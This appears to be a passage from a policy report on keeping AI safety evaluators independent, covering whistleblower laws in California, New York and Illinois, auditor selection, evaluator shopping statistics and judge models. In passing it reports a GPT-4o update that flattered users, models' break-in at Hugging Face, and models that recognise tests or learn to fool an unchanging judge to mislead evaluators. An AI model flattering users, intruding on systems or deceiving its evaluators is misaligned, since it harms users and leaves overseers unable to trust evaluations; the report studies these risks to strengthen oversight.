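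This is good evidence that dependence does not always silence evaluators. It can't show how often they prevail, because when managers overrule a finding, it usually stays inside the company. In 2025 OpenAI had released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, despite some testers' doubts, so its record includes both outcomes.

If managers overrule a finding, staff may need to tell somebody else. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) traces the protections in California's SB 53 to concerns from employees of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

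*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that any employee can tell the authorities about a suspected breach of the law, including misleading public statements about catastrophic risk by a large developer. If a danger breaks no law, only "covered employees" are protected for reporting it, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected only if the danger threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

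Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly updates to the board. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, with a burden of proof that favours her, and can recover attorney's fees. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company at the large-developer threshold of $500 million a year.

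SB 53 does not protect contractors from retaliation, although developers often hire them for safety tests. It also does not protect outside evaluation companies, even if they help a government investigation.

New York's RAISE Act originally protected contractors and subcontractors as well as employees. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 removed those protections and an annual audit. But New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers a significant danger to even one person. Comparing only the two states' AI laws would therefore understate New York's protections for whistleblowers.

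Illinois combines both approaches in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which, like the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law bans contracts that stop covered employees from disclosing violations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Covered employees may also call a hotline run by the state attorney general (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The same bill extends the state's general Whistleblower Act to good-faith reports of violations (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

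### Outside testers and government institutes

A developer can end an outside tester's work by denying it access to the next model, even if the tester has secure funding. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a self-described policy commitment. A developer could replace a critical tester with a friendlier one and still describe the new arrangement truthfully.

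Developers sometimes invite scrutiny at an awkward moment, as OpenAI did when it let METR and Redwood Research investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. These invitations are valuable, but the developer can choose whom to invite and when.

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so developers don't control their evaluators' pay, but developers still control access to the models. The UK's AI Security Institute had no chance to test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it in September 2026. The United States set up a government review of new models by executive order in June 2026, but Latham & Watkins describes it as voluntary.

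Governments can also remove the rules that evaluators rely on. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The law firm Akerman attributes the repeal to political pressure and a lawsuit by xAI, which the United States joined. Cooley reported that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so, Illinois might lose its audit requirement before any audit took place.

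### Who picks the Illinois auditor

From January 1, 2028, the Illinois law requires every large developer of the most advanced models to undergo a yearly independent audit. The developer selects and pays the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must also have relevant expertise and disclose conflicts of interest, and its lead auditor must sign the report. A developer that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

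These rules prevent a developer from openly buying a verdict but not from hiring a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client still has a reason to be lenient. American listed companies choose their auditors in much the same way, and some shop for a favourable opinion.

Unlike most outside testers, the auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But the developer may require the auditor to work on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer decides what to redact from the report before publishing it, for permitted reasons such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the state receives only the redacted version and that no state body has an explicit right to the full one. The developer must describe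 and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing what it removed.

The audit examines only whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own published safety framework, and how well its internal controls work. A model could therefore pass because its developer had faithfully followed a weak framework.

Qualified auditors will be scarce. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) complain in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI, both likely subjects of these audits, supported the bill.

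A shortage of auditors could make them bolder, since a developer that must have an audit can't easily replace them. But auditors will also have few clients. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only one publicly known developer, OpenAI, that met both the computing and revenue thresholds. Even if several more qualify by 2028, an auditor that specialises in this work could lose much of its income by losing a single client.

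### Five testers and one published verdict

Suppose a model is unsafe and each of five testers would wrongly clear it with probability 0.2. If someone assigns one tester at random, the model gets a clearance 20% of the time. If the developer can try all five in private and publish one verdict, it fails only when all five object. Their errors being independent, the chance of a clearance is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

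This can happen even if every tester is honest and unafraid, and even if the developer does not know in advance who is lenient. Legal protection for the four testers whose reports go unpublished would change nothing unless they could publish those reports themselves.

Private trials also make a clearance less informative, even when the tester is honest. Suppose that half of all models are unsafe and that each tester independently clears 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If each developer is randomly assigned one tester, 18% of cleared models are unsafe, compared with 40% if developers can privately try up to five testers.

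Human testers may share blind spots, as the AI judges did. In a simple model of this, all five testers give the same verdict on some share of unsafe models and err independently on the rest. That share equals the correlation between any two testers' errors. The table uses the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured for their ten judges (0.21) and for the three leading models (0.56). Nobody has shown that human testers' errors are similarly correlated.

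| How an unsafe model can get cleared | Independent errors | Correlation 0.21 | Correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tries five, publishes one | 67% | 57% | 41% |
| One tester assigned at random | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All five publish, and all must clear it | 0.03% | 4% | 11% |

Shared errors make shopping for a tester less useful to the developer, because five testers with the same blind spot offer fewer independent chances of approval. They also make unanimous approval much less reassuring. Requiring unanimity would also block many safe models. If each of five testers wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, independently of the others, at least one will object to 41% of them.

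Private trials can have an innocent purpose. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, so that they can find and fix problems early. A developer that fixes them should get a better verdict next time. But a developer can also use a trial to learn how strict an auditor is. One solution would be to allow unlimited trials but require developers to register each one beforehand and disclose its result.

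### Which remedies carry over

Random assignment suits AI evaluation well because it stops developers from shopping for a favorable evaluator. It was also part of the package of reforms in Gujarat that made pollution auditors more truthful. It requires a list of competent evaluators, which may be short. If the list had only two, a developer that could shop privately between them would get the unsafe model cleared 36% of the time. Random assignment would therefore still help, but each developer would soon know both evaluators well.

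A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license independent verification organisations to audit large developers. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has told officials to study a similar system. Licensing could exclude incompetent or corrupt auditors. But under the federal draft, the developer would still hire its auditor and could pick the most lenient one with a licence.

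Illinois would need few new administrative arrangements to pool auditors' pay. The state may already charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of administering the law. With a change to the law, it could collect auditors' pay in the same way, at a flat rate. Pooling payment would not be enough if developers could still choose their auditors.

Back-checks should be easier for AI models than for factories in one respect, because a second team can test an exact copy of the model, while a chimney's emissions change between visits. For this to work, the developer must keep that version and give the second team access to it. The developer might also use its power over note-taking and copying to withhold the first team's evidence, and a model that recognises the test could mislead both teams in the same way.

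Fixed terms are less promising, although they would end an auditor's hope of renewal. New audit firms in several countries made more errors or did weaker work at first, and an auditor of AI systems would have to learn systems that the developer keeps replacing. With few qualified auditors, barring one from returning after its term could also leave nobody competent to take over.

Whistleblower protection applies fairly directly to developers' employees. Outside testers are harder to protect, because a developer can give many ordinary reasons for not inviting one back. A legal right to test the next model would protect them better than a right to sue over lost access. Protection also needs a safeguard against false reports like those that weak employees filed in the Hamburg experiment. California provides one by requiring reasonable cause, which doesn't make an employee wait for an investigation.

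The analogy with human overseers fails most clearly for judge models. A judge model has no career to protect, so dismissing one does not frighten the others. A developer can replace every judge in an afternoon, whereas replacing an inspectorate's staff takes years. The developer can restore the old judge just as quickly if someone has kept a copy.

An old copy of the judge can also help show whether the model has improved or the judge has become more lenient. Suppose last year's judge found 20 faults in every 100 answers, and this year's judge finds eight in every 100 of the new model's answers. If the old judge also finds eight in the new answers, the model has probably improved. If it still finds 20, the change of judge explains the drop. The comparison works only if nobody has trained the new model to satisfy the old judge, because a model can more easily learn to fool a judge that never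 changes. Having people check a small, regularly renewed set of answers would help detect this.
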